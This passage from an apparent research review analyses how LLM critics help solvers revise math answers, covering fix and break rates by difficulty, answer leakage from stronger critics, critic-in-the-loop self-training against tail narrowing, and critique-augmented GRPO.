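Models already answer most easy questions correctly, so a critic has few wrong answers to fix and many right answers that it could make wrong. A gain that grows with difficulty therefore doesn't show that the critic's advice is better on hard questions. To show that, the share of wrong answers that get fixed would have to stay at least as high as questions get harder, but in most of the data it falls.

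Xi and colleagues compared five critics on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed a slightly larger share of the solver's wrong answers on MATH than on GSM8K, but the other four fixed only about half as large a share on MATH as on GSM8K. With those four, the solver also gained fewer points on MATH, although it had almost twice as many wrong answers to fix there.

*DeepCritic* (2025) describes a 7B critic trained to examine each step at length, and its results show a steeper drop on harder questions. With Qwen2.5-7B as the solver, critiques fixed about 18% of the wrong answers on MATH500 and 5% on the much harder AIME. With Qwen2.5-72B, they fixed about 30% and 6%. The 7B solver still gained more points on AIME (5.0) than on MATH500 (3.2), because 93% of its first answers on AIME were wrong. The 72B solver gained more on MATH500 (5.0) than on AIME (3.3).

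*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* suggests that gains are largest at intermediate difficulty. The study compared revisions written with and without feedback, so unlike most studies, it controls for the effect of simply trying again. It used real complaints and 2,000 responses that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The last column of the table is the gain from feedback divided by the share of problems that remained after revision without it.

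| Model and type of problem | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Gain in points | Gain as a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted faults | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Small model, planted faults | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 | 61% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

The problems get harder for the solving model from the top row to the bottom. The gain in points rises and then falls, while the share in the last column falls throughout. Four cases with two models are too few to establish a general curve, but a falling fix rate would produce a peak in the middle.

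### Questions a model failed four times

A sharper test uses only questions that the solver keeps getting wrong, so there are no correct answers to break and only the fix rate matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* to motivate a training method, Critique-GRPO. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO, and its scores stopped rising after about 120 steps. The best version still got 29% of 4,000 training questions wrong on all four tries.

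The model then revised each of its wrong solutions using one of three kinds of feedback: a statement that the solution was incorrect, that statement plus the correct final answer, or a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o. A question counted as solved if at least one revision reached the right answer. The researchers repeated the test with two other models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

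| Solver | Questions failed in four tries | Of these, solved after "incorrect" | Solved after "incorrect" and the final answer | Solved after a step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B solved about 640 of the roughly 1,160 questions it had failed when given critiques, and about 80 when given the bare statement. It made fewer revisions with critiques, because GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of the wrong solutions. After a critique, 36.5% of revisions were correct, compared with 2.1% after the bare statement.

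Critiques helped much less with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It had failed only about 150 questions, and it solved 30 of them after critiques, compared with 13 after the bare statement. The questions that a strong solver fails are probably harder than those a weak one fails, so this result fits the falling fix rate in the other studies. But the solvers also differ in other ways, so difficulty may not fully explain the result.

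The most surprising result is how little the correct answer helped. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding it made the result worse by about two questions. Zhang and colleagues explain in their appendix that an answer without reasoning gives the model little guidance. It doesn't show which step failed or what to do instead.

This explains why the model couldn't find a sound solution, but not why it didn't copy the answer. The automatic check looked only at final answers, so copying would have counted as success, yet 98% of these revisions failed. The revision prompt may be partly responsible. Its instructions are to correct the errors identified in the critique and to reason step by step, but a critique that contains only the answer identifies no errors.

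### What a plain retry would have solved

Choosing questions because the solver failed them creates a problem that sorting questions into levels doesn't. If the solver revises only its failures, merely trying again can only help. If it revises every answer, right or wrong, trying again gains nothing on average, so a solver that is right 20% of the time stays at 20%.

If a model solves a question one time in five, it has a 41% chance of failing four times in a row and a 59% chance of solving the question at least once in four new attempts. A set of questions chosen because the model failed each one four times will therefore include some on which it was just unlucky, and part of any later success will come from better luck.

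Telling the model only that its solution is wrong controls for some of this, since the model gets to try again without any advice. But the prompt also contains the old solution, which the model may copy, so the retry isn't quite a fresh attempt. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include fresh attempts. On the domain-knowledge benchmark of Yen and colleagues, fresh attempts did only slightly better than retries after a notice of failure. If the same is true in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, luck explains little of the gap between 7% and 55%.

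Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* before introducing their training method, GOLF. They took 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in four tries and collected four revisions for each. The critic, Qwen3-235B, was about 29 times the size of the solver. In one condition, the solver saw its other failed attempts at the same problem instead of a critique.

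| What the solver received | Problems solved in four revisions | Correct revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the solution was wrong | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.65% |
| A critique | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| Both | 30.4% | 17.55% |

The zeros in the first row are hard to believe as a measurement. If each revision had even a 0.5% chance of success, 2,000 revisions would produce about ten correct ones, and the chance of none would be less than one in 20,000. The zeros may only reflect how the researchers chose the problems, all of which started at zero, or the solver may have repeated its old answer every time. In either case, the row doesn't show what a plain retry would achieve.

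The condition with other failed attempts is a better comparison. It involved no stronger model, and none of the attempts contained a correct final answer, yet it led to 94 solved problems, compared with 138 for critiques. Luck may account for some of the solutions in both conditions.

Critiques worked more consistently than showing the model other attempts. On problems with at least one correct revision, an average of 2.5 of the four revisions were correct with critiques, compared with 1.4 with other attempts. Huang and colleagues suggest that seeing other attempts broadens the model's search without showing it which of its ideas are right.

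They also argue that the two kinds of feedback complement each other, because the combination did best. The evidence is thin, since adding the other attempts to the critiques solved 14 more problems and produced 11 more correct revisions out of 2,000.

### Advice or a leaked solution

A critic much stronger than the solver may solve the problem itself and pass on the solution. This would also produce larger gains on hard questions, where the critic's solution is more likely to contain something the solver lacks.

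In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer, so its critiques could easily leak solutions. A critic at inference wouldn't have the answer, so GPT-4o would probably achieve less than 55.4% in use.

One of their examples shows how a leak can work. A sphere sits inside a cone and touches its base and sides, and the sphere's surface area equals the area of the base. The task is to find the cosine of the angle at the tip of the cone's cross-section. The critique says that a formula in the solution is wrong, gives the correct one, outlines the remaining steps and states the answer, 7/25.

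The paper presents the revision as a success because it ends with 7/25, but the revision's steps don't lead to that answer. They keep the wrong height from the old solution, which makes the tangent of half the angle 1 and the cosine 0. The last line then replaces the tangent with the correct value, 3/4, without deriving it, and gets 7/25. The model probably worked backwards from the answer in the critique.

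Such cases can't explain most of the gain, since models that received only the final answer rarely reached it. The explanation must have produced most of the gain. But it's unclear whether the explanation helped by showing what was wrong or by outlining the solution, and the critique of the cone solution does both.

Zhang and colleagues also tried putting complete expert solutions into the critiques, but this helped less than one might expect. The models tended to write a few concluding sentences and the correct answer instead of working through the steps. A leaked solution can therefore lead to a correct answer with hardly any reasoning behind it, and an automatic check of the final answer won't detect this.

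The same paper gives a theoretical argument that critiques should help most on long problems. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options for each, and only one sequence is right. A solver that learns only whether the whole sequence is correct may have to try all S^L sequences. If a critic identifies the first wrong step after each try, the number of tries falls to about L × S. If the critic also supplies the correct step, the number falls to about L. With ten steps and ten options for each, the three counts are about 10 billion, 100 and 10.

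The argument assumes that the critic always finds the first error, but real critics find errors less reliably on harder problems. In the fastest case, the critic supplies every correct step the solver lacks, so it is effectively solving the problem itself.

*DeepCritic* compares critics that leaked answers to different degrees. Each critic had instructions to stop at the first wrong step, but one, a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, often continued to the end and gave the correct answer, so the paper lists that critic's results separately. The table shows the solver's accuracy in percent.

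| Solver and test | No critic | DeepCritic | Critic that leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 74.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 6.7 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 11.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

On MATH500, DeepCritic achieved about half of the leaking critic's gain with the 7B solver and more than three quarters with the 72B solver. This suggests critics can help without giving answers away. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage, because the two critics were trained differently and may also differ in how well they find errors. The AIME results cover only 60 questions, so one question changes the score by 1.7 points.

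The leaking critic also shows that an instruction may not be enough to prevent leaks. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) also relies on an instruction, asking a teacher model to guide the student "without directly providing the full answer". A filter is a stronger safeguard. Jiang and colleagues used one to mask the correct answer, and full feedback still helped Llama 4 Maverick far more on AIME than only being told that its answer was wrong. That gain can't have come from copying the answer, although the critic could still have passed on the method.

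Another way to limit leakage is to use a critic that is weaker than the solver. Xi and colleagues' 3B critic helped a 14B solver on MATH, though it could probably find few solutions that the solver couldn't. DeepCritic's help for the 72B solver on MATH500 is less convincing evidence, because the 7B model it was built from scored only three points lower on that benchmark and may have been able to solve some of the questions the larger model missed.

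*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that a revision can succeed without help from the critique. It keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful as guidance. This removes vague critiques that happened to precede a correct revision. But it might still keep a critique that contains the whole solution, because that is also relevant and useful.

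## Self-training with a critic in the loop

A critic that rarely repairs a solution to a hard question can be much more useful in training than to someone who needs one answer. In training, a program checks every revision against the answer key, so even one success in twenty tries gives the solver a worked solution to a question it would otherwise learn nothing from. Xi and colleagues therefore used their critic in self-training to counter tail narrowing.

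### How hard questions drop out

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, ten times each, and gets the easy ones right 90% of the time and the hard ones 2% of the time. The training data would contain about 900 correct solutions to easy questions and 20 to hard ones, so the hard questions would supply about 2% of the data despite being half of the questions. Each hard question would have an 82% chance of yielding no correct solutions.

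With 100 samples per question instead of ten, about 87 of the hard questions would have at least one correct solution, up from 18. But they would still supply only 2% of the data, because the number of correct solutions grows tenfold for easy and hard questions alike. The model then trains on this data, and the next round starts from the trained model. If its success rate rises to 95% on the easy questions and falls to 1% on the hard ones, the hard questions' share of the data halves.

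Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, looked for this effect in Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. On GSM8K, most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per question, three of the models did worse after self-training than after plain fine-tuning on the reference solutions. Accuracy improved when the researchers added a reference solution for every question the model had failed. The models' own solutions were also shorter than the reference solutions, more predictable in wording, and concentrated on easier questions.

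A larger experiment used 10,000 questions from GSM8K, MATH and AQuA. Compared with fine-tuning on reference solutions, self-training raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.5% to 59.1% but lowered it on the harder MATH from 15.0% to 11.7%, as one would expect if hard questions were dropping out of the training data. But of the other models, Llama2 and DeepSeek-Math improved on both benchmarks, and Mistral got worse on both.

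Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, followed the process over five rounds in Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The original questions were balanced across five difficulty levels, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the model's correct solutions and the hardest almost none. Questions that the model always solved took up more of the data over the rounds. Solutions to the hardest questions shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, and by the fifth round they were the shortest of any level. Drawing 16 samples per question instead of four raised accuracy by 3.9 points in the first round but lowered it by 0.4 in the fifth.

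### One round of the loop

The loop starts from the solver that Xi and colleagues used at inference, which had already learned from reference solutions and example revisions. Each round then has six steps:

1. The current solver writes N solutions to every training question, at temperature 0.7.
2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and puts the correct solutions straight into the training data.
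3. The critic reads each wrong solution and writes L critiques of it.
4. The solver writes a revision for each critique.
5. The program checks the revisions and adds the correct ones to the training data.
6. The researchers fine-tune the solver on the new data together with the reference solutions and the example revisions.

The fifth step stores each successful revision without the failed attempt or the critique, so the solver learns to produce the corrected solution on the first try. To limit overfitting, the sixth step always trains the solver from its state before the loop. Only the data carries improvements from one round to the next, and the critic doesn't change.

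If the solver gets a question right with probability p and the critic's fix rate on it is f, the expected number of correct solutions per round is

N[p + (1 − p)Lf].

The second term is largest where the solver fails most, so a critic can shift the balance towards hard questions even if it is much worse on them. The next table continues the example with ten samples for each of 200 questions and assumed fix rates of 30% on easy questions and 5% on hard ones.

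| Method | Solutions to easy questions | Solutions to hard questions | Share from hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 900 | 20 | 2% |
| One critique per wrong solution | 930 | 69 | 7% |
| Four critiques per wrong solution | 1,020 | 216 | 17% |

If all tries were independent, the number of hard questions with at least one correct solution would rise from 18 to about 51 with one critique and about 90 with four. But revisions of the same failed solution probably succeed or fail together more often than independent tries would.

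Tail narrowing should be milder here than in the example, because the reference solutions stay in the data every round. With one reference solution per question, the hard questions' share would start at 11% instead of 2%. Xi and colleagues gave ordinary self-training the same reference solutions, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

### What the answer key does

When only wrong solutions go to the critic, the break rate drops out of the break-even formula. From a starting accuracy of a, one round of critique and revision then leads to

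a + (1 − a)f,

which can't be lower than a. The 8B critic's inferred break rate of 37% on MATH, its worst weakness at inference, does no damage here. The answer key would prevent the damage even if the critic read every solution, since the program could keep the original whenever a revision spoiled it. Sending only the wrong ones mainly saves computation.

The critic also has much less need to detect errors when an answer key identifies the wrong solutions. In Xi and colleagues' experiment with a 3B critic and Qwen2.5 solvers, the critic helped more when it was given only the solutions the answer key marked wrong than when it had to read them all. Detection still matters a little, because the call is wasted if the critic approves a wrong solution.

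However, the answer key can check only the final answer, so flawed solutions can pass. Ding and colleagues give an example about a woman's monthly budget. The reference solution calculates her spending on food and travel, halves her rent because she has found a flatmate, adds the two to get $3,000, and subtracts that from her $5,000 salary. Llama2, which had seen this solution as a hint, began by stating that her expenses were $3,000 and did only the subtraction. Its answer was right, so the solution would have entered the training data without its most important steps. In other cases, the model copied the correct answer after reasoning that didn't lead to it.

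Critiques that state the answer can cause the same problem, and the risk is higher in the loop because it uses the questions the critic was trained on. Guo and colleagues had the image model correct its own wrong solutions and discarded corrections with wrong answers. Also discarding corrections that contained no written reasoning raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 42.9% to 44.2%.

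### Results after three rounds

With ten samples per question, three rounds of ordinary self-training raised accuracy from 54.8% to 64.6% on GSM8K and from 17.2% to 20.2% on MATH. With the critic in the loop, accuracy reached 75.5% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. These scores are for single answers from the solver, with no critic at inference.

Accuracy with ordinary self-training improved at first, then stalled or declined, while accuracy with the critic kept rising for longer. With the critic, the training data also contained a larger share of hard questions and a smaller share of easy ones. The gain in test accuracy from adding the critic was small on easy questions and much larger on hard ones.

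The procedure almost guarantees the shift in the data, since only failed attempts get extra tries. The test results are better evidence, because neither the solver nor the critic had trained on the test questions. The pattern by difficulty has the same limitation here as it did at inference, but the 11-point advantage on MATH means that the critic's help on the training questions carried over to new ones.

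Xi and colleagues removed the extra effort on hard questions to test how much it contributed. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and MATH.

| Samples per question | With extra effort on hard questions | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.1 / 25.5 | 65.8 / 23.9 |
| 5 | 72.3 / 28.0 | 69.4 / 26.6 |
| 10 | 75.4 / 31.3 | 70.1 / 27.9 |

With ten samples, removing the extra effort lowered the score by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH. If removing it meant one critique per wrong solution instead of L, the solver also got fewer tries, so part of the loss may come from using less computation rather than from spreading it evenly. Using the extra effort for several revisions of each critique, instead of several critiques, gave similar scores. The reduced version still scored well above ordinary self-training, keeping about half of the critic's advantage on GSM8K and about 70% on MATH.

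In the first row, the full method with three samples per question beat ordinary self-training with ten by 4.5 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. With three samples, the full method makes between 3 and 3 + 6L calls per question, depending on how many of the three solutions are wrong. Unless L was large, the extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Some of the advantage may come from GPT-4o, because the critic learned from GPT-4o's critiques and passed on what it learned to the solver. Ordinary self-training had no such help beyond the example revisions that both methods used. A fairer comparison would be with a solver trained on GPT-4o's own solutions to the questions it had failed, but the study doesn't include one.

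### Other ways to reach hard questions

A critic is only one way to get more correct solutions to hard questions. Ding and colleagues compared several methods on their four models. Whenever fewer than half of the eight samples for a question were correct, the model tried again, either unaided or with help. One kind of help was feedback from Llama3-70B-Instruct, which was given the failed attempt and a reference solution. Another was the beginning of the reference solution, which the model had to continue. They call this state reset, and they revealed more steps after each failure.

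In one example, a family of three earners has an average income of 735 rupees. One of them dies and the average falls to 650. The model calculated the dead person's income as 735 × 3 − 650 × 3 = 255. The feedback was that only two earners remained, so the second product should be 650 × 2, and the model revised its answer to 905, which is correct.

The next table shows average accuracy on the three benchmarks used in training and, in brackets, the share of training questions for which the model found at least one correct solution.

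| Model | Eight samples | Up to 128 unaided tries on hard questions | Feedback from a 70B critic | Start of a reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.5% (53%) | 23.8% (81%) | 25.0% (96%) | 25.9% (82%) |
| Llama3-8B | 36.9% (69%) | 37.6% (89%) | 39.3% (97%) | 41.6% (90%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 52.2% (80%) | 52.4% (92%) | 55.7% (97%) | 55.0% (94%) |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (62%) | 28.3% (85%) | 29.0% (96%) | 31.2% (87%) |

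Self-training with feedback beat self-training on unaided attempts for every model and needed far fewer samples. For Llama3-8B, it used 0.31 million samples, compared with 1.26 million without feedback. Starting from part of a reference solution did better still for three of the four models, even though it solved fewer of the training questions, so covering more questions is evidently not enough. Ding and colleagues suggest that starting from different points produces more varied solutions. On three benchmarks that the models hadn't trained on, feedback and partial solutions performed nearly equally well.

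The feedback also helped much less than Xi and colleagues' trained critic did. For Llama3-8B, it raised accuracy by 2.5 points over ordinary self-training, compared with about 11 points for their critic. The experiments used different questions, critics and numbers of attempts, and only Xi and colleagues first taught the solver to use critiques, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

Repeating correct solutions to hard questions can also rebalance the data, without any new solutions. Guo and colleagues repeated them until every solved question appeared equally often. With 16 samples per question, this cut the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. Accuracy on the benchmark used in training rose from 43.0% to 47.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 66.8% to 71.6% for InternVL2.5-4B. Some of the benefit of a critic in the loop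 could therefore come from better balance, which takes almost no extra work. However, repetition can't help with questions that have no correct solution, and Xi and colleagues didn't test it alongside their critic.

Training on hard questions doesn't always help a small model. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a 1.5B model trained with GRPO on only the three easier levels of MATH reached 29.0% on level 4, while the same model trained on all five levels reached 12.5%. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) guarantees progress in self-training only on tasks of moderate difficulty. In its experiments, accuracy drifted down when the tasks were too easy and became unstable, sometimes collapsing, when they were too hard. A critic may avoid part of this problem because it raises the success rate on hard questions before the solver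 trains on them, but neither paper tests this.

For very hard problems, changing the approach may matter more than correcting a solution. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, selected programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They asked the model to propose several approaches to each problem, either as a list or as the branches of a decision tree. The model then wrote a solution for each approach, with the approach as a hidden instruction.

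The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each kind of data and tested each copy on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks. The figures are averages over those two benchmarks.

| Training data | Problems solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.9% |
| Correct solutions from 4 ordinary samples | 1.1% |
| Correct solutions from 64 ordinary samples | 1.8% |
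| Correct solutions from 4 approaches in a tree | 6.7% |
| Correct solutions from 4 approaches in a list | 7.6% |
| Only wrong solutions from 4 approaches in a list | 5.4% |

Four varied attempts helped a great deal, even when every solution in the training data was wrong, while sixteen times as many ordinary samples helped very little. This complicates the case for critics, because a critique often leads the solver to try a different approach, and some of its value in training might come from that added variety rather than from correcting errors. To test this, Xi and colleagues would have had to train on the failed revisions as well, which their method discards.

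A critic can also make failed attempts useful without revising them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a critic to judge each step of an agent's failed attempts to fix software bugs. The wrong steps stayed in the text but were left out of the training loss, so the agent learned from the sound steps and its recoveries without learning to repeat the mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this raised the share of problems solved by 3.7%, to 32.2%. Discarding the failed attempts raised it by 2.4%. The method works even when no revision would succeed, but it depends on the critic's verdict on every step, which tests of the finished program can't check.

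### Adding the critic again at inference

Xi and colleagues also gave each trained solver the critic at inference. Each cell in the table lists percent accuracy without the critic, then with it.

| Training | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote of five | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions only | 54.8 → 63.3 | 54.5 → 75.4 | 17.2 → 24.3 | 15.6 → 30.7 |
| Ordinary self-training | 64.6 → 70.2 | 70.6 → 78.2 | 20.2 → 27.0 | 23.0 → 31.4 |
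| Critic in the loop | 75.5 → 75.8 | 80.1 → 82.8 | 31.3 → 31.4 | 35.1 → 36.8 |

The critic helped the first solver most, but it still added 5.6 and 6.8 points to single answers after ordinary self-training. After training with the critic, it added only 0.3 and 0.1 points to single answers, and 2.7 and 1.7 to the vote. The gains to the vote took 15 calls per question instead of five, and the study doesn't report what a plain vote over 15 answers would have reached.

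For a developer who already has a critic, the results in the table favour using it in training. After training with the critic in the loop, the solver's single unaided answer, which takes one call, was about as accurate as a vote over five full chains before self-training, which takes 15 calls. The single answer scored 75.5% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH, compared with 75.4% and 30.7% for the vote.

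Xi and colleagues conclude that training had "distilled" the critic into the solver, meaning that the solver now avoids the mistakes the critic would have pointed out, so the critic has little left to add. The solver certainly learned from the critic, but the small gains at inference don't show that it learned everything it could have from the critic.

A simpler explanation is that the solver had become too accurate for this critic to help. If the 8B critic's fix rate and inferred break rate had stayed the same as with the first solver, the break-even formula would predict these changes in single-answer accuracy, in points.

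| Solver | GSM8K, predicted | GSM8K, measured | MATH, predicted | MATH, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary self-training | +4.5 | +5.6 | +5.5 | +6.8 |
| After training with the critic | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The predictions come close, though they assume that the study's helpfulness score is the fix rate. Training with the critic happened to bring the solver almost exactly to the critic's break-even accuracy, about 76% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH. At that accuracy, the critic could still be correcting many wrong answers while spoiling just as many right ones. If so, a solver that had reached the same accuracy another way would have gained just as little from the critic.

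The other results in the study fit this explanation better than complete distillation. Two thirds of the solver's answers on MATH were still wrong, so many errors remained to correct. The critic was evidently still changing answers, sometimes for the better, because it increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer in five from 89.1% to 91.8% on GSM8K and from 51.0% to 53.1% on MATH.

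The critic may also have become outdated. It had learned from the mistakes of the original Llama-3-8B, and three rounds of training probably removed the most common ones. Li and colleagues observed a similar change in the failures of agents trained with reinforcement learning. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and mapped the descriptions by similarity. On shopping and search tasks, the failures formed compact clusters that moved far during training. On household and science tasks, the clusters also moved but overlapped more.

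*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds that a critic has to adapt to what the solver can repair. The best advice is at the limit of what the solver can carry out, and that limit changes from round to round as the solver improves. The paper's method therefore updates the critic and the solver in turn.

Another possibility is that the solver had become worse at using critiques, because plain solutions increasingly outnumbered the 8,000 example revisions in its training data. This seems less likely, because ordinary self-training also adds thousands of plain solutions to the same 8,000 revisions, and the critic remained useful there.

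Later work by the same group suggests that training a solver doesn't by itself make a critic redundant. In the Critique-RL study, Xi and colleagues trained one solver directly with reinforcement learning and paired an unchanged one with a trained critic. The unchanged solver, working with the critic in chains of solution, critique and revision, did better than the trained solver answering in parallel. But neither solver had trained with a critic's help, so the experiment doesn't test distillation.

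Two measurements on the solver trained in the loop would largely settle the question. The first is the critic's fix and break rates after training. If the solver had absorbed the critic's advice, the fix rate should have fallen sharply, whereas the break-even explanation doesn't require either rate to change. The second is the effect of a new critic trained on the solver's remaining errors. If the gains came back, the old critic had gone stale.

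## Critiques inside reinforcement learning

Unlike self-training, GRPO also learns from wrong solutions, and it has become the usual reinforcement learning method for mathematics. But it has its own weakness on hard questions, which several research groups now use critiques to address.

### When every answer in a group is wrong

GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group, so if all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the solver learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the same comparison is also a strength, because it adjusts automatically for how hard the question is.

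If a correct revision replaces one of the eight wrong answers, the average reward becomes 0.125. The revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each of the seven wrong answers gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. The solver can now learn from all eight answers because one success makes all their advantages nonzero.

Standard GRPO would also divide these numbers by the group's standard deviation, 0.33, giving about +2.6 and −0.4. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out this division and a correction for the length of each answer. The division matters most for questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. In an experiment in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), these questions accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO, compared with 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

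If the solver answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers teaches it nothing is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

A group of eight answers has a less than 1% chance of being all correct or all wrong if the solver gets the question right half the time, but an 85% chance if it gets the question right 2% of the time. The solver learns nothing from such groups, and a moderate average success rate can hide how common they are. If the solver has a 30% chance on every question, about 6% of groups are all correct or all wrong. If it has a 2% chance on half the questions and a 58% chance on the rest, the average is still 30%, but the share of such groups rises to 43%.

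Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups from one training run and found that 54.75% were all wrong and 14.50% all right. In a run on MATH with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that 58.8% of groups had no difference in reward, with the share rising from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Critiques can't help with any part of such a rise that comes from questions the solver has mastered. Groups with uniform rewards are most common on deliberately hard data. On 20,830 visual mathematics problems described in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a 2B model answered correctly 3.6% of the time, and 85–97% of its groups started out all wrong.

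*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a larger share of questions on which every attempt was wrong predicted lower performance during training. Causation may run both ways, since a weaker model also gets every attempt wrong on more questions.

Some remedies don't involve a critic. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards uninformative groups and samples again. This keeps the updates useful, but a question the solver can't answer still contributes nothing. Larger groups help only slowly, since a solver with a 2% success rate needs 35 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), doubling GRPO's samples per question from four to eight raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on mathematics benchmarks from 51.7% to 52.3%.

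### How Critique-GRPO adds revisions

Zhang and colleagues' Critique-GRPO begins with seven answers to each training question. The answer key supplies the rewards, and GPT-4o writes a step-by-step critique of each answer. If GPT-4o's verdict differs from the key, it writes the critique again.

If all seven answers are wrong, the solver revises each one after reading its critique. The method then selects k of the revisions for training, choosing correct ones where they exist and random ones otherwise. In the main experiments k is 1, so the final group has seven first answers and one revision. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from the main text here, because it revises every answer even when some of the seven are correct.)

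All eight answers share one baseline, the average reward of the combined group, as in the example above. If the selected revision is also wrong, every advantage is still zero.

In the comparison, ordinary GRPO trains on eight first answers per question, and Critique-GRPO also trains on eight solutions. But Critique-GRPO may generate fourteen solutions and seven critiques to get its eight. Zhang and colleagues report that Critique-GRPO took 2% more GPU time than GRPO to train one model and 6.5% more to train another. These figures probably exclude the computation GPT-4o used to write the critiques.

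The solver wrote its revision with the old answer and the critique in its prompt. Training removes both, and raises the probability of the revision given only the question. Without that help, some words of the revision are unlikely, especially where it departs from the solver's usual approach. An ordinary update may learn little from those words, so the method uses a shaping term,

ρ = π / (π + γ), with γ = 0.1,

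where π is the solver's current probability for each token of the revision. Differentiating ρ gives the usual gradient of log π multiplied by a weight of γπ / (π + γ)². The weight depends on the token's probability as follows:

| Probability of the token | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the update | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Tokens with a probability near 10% count nearly three times as much as those the solver would almost certainly have written. The weight drops again for extremely unlikely tokens, so the solver learns most from moderately unlikely ones. If the revision is wrong, the same weights apply to the penalty.

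Revisions can also pull the solver too far from its own way of writing. Zhang and colleagues tried ratios of first answers to revisions from 1:1 to 7:1, and training was stable and most effective at 7:1. At that ratio, one revision still counts as much as seven first answers together, because the training objective averages over the first answers and the revisions separately, then adds the two averages. The method also drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, to let the solver make larger changes.

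### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested it on eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. One alternative they tested was Xi and colleagues' critic-in-the-loop fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
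| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuning on correct first answers | 34.3 | 54.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct revisions | 35.2 | 59.4 |
| Critic-in-the-loop fine-tuning (both) | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Ordinary GRPO, without a critic, beat critic-in-the-loop fine-tuning by 5.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 7.9 with Qwen3-8B. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on the same eight benchmarks, with 33.6% for the fine-tuning method and 39.6% for GRPO. A developer with an answer key would therefore do better to switch from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning before adding a critic.

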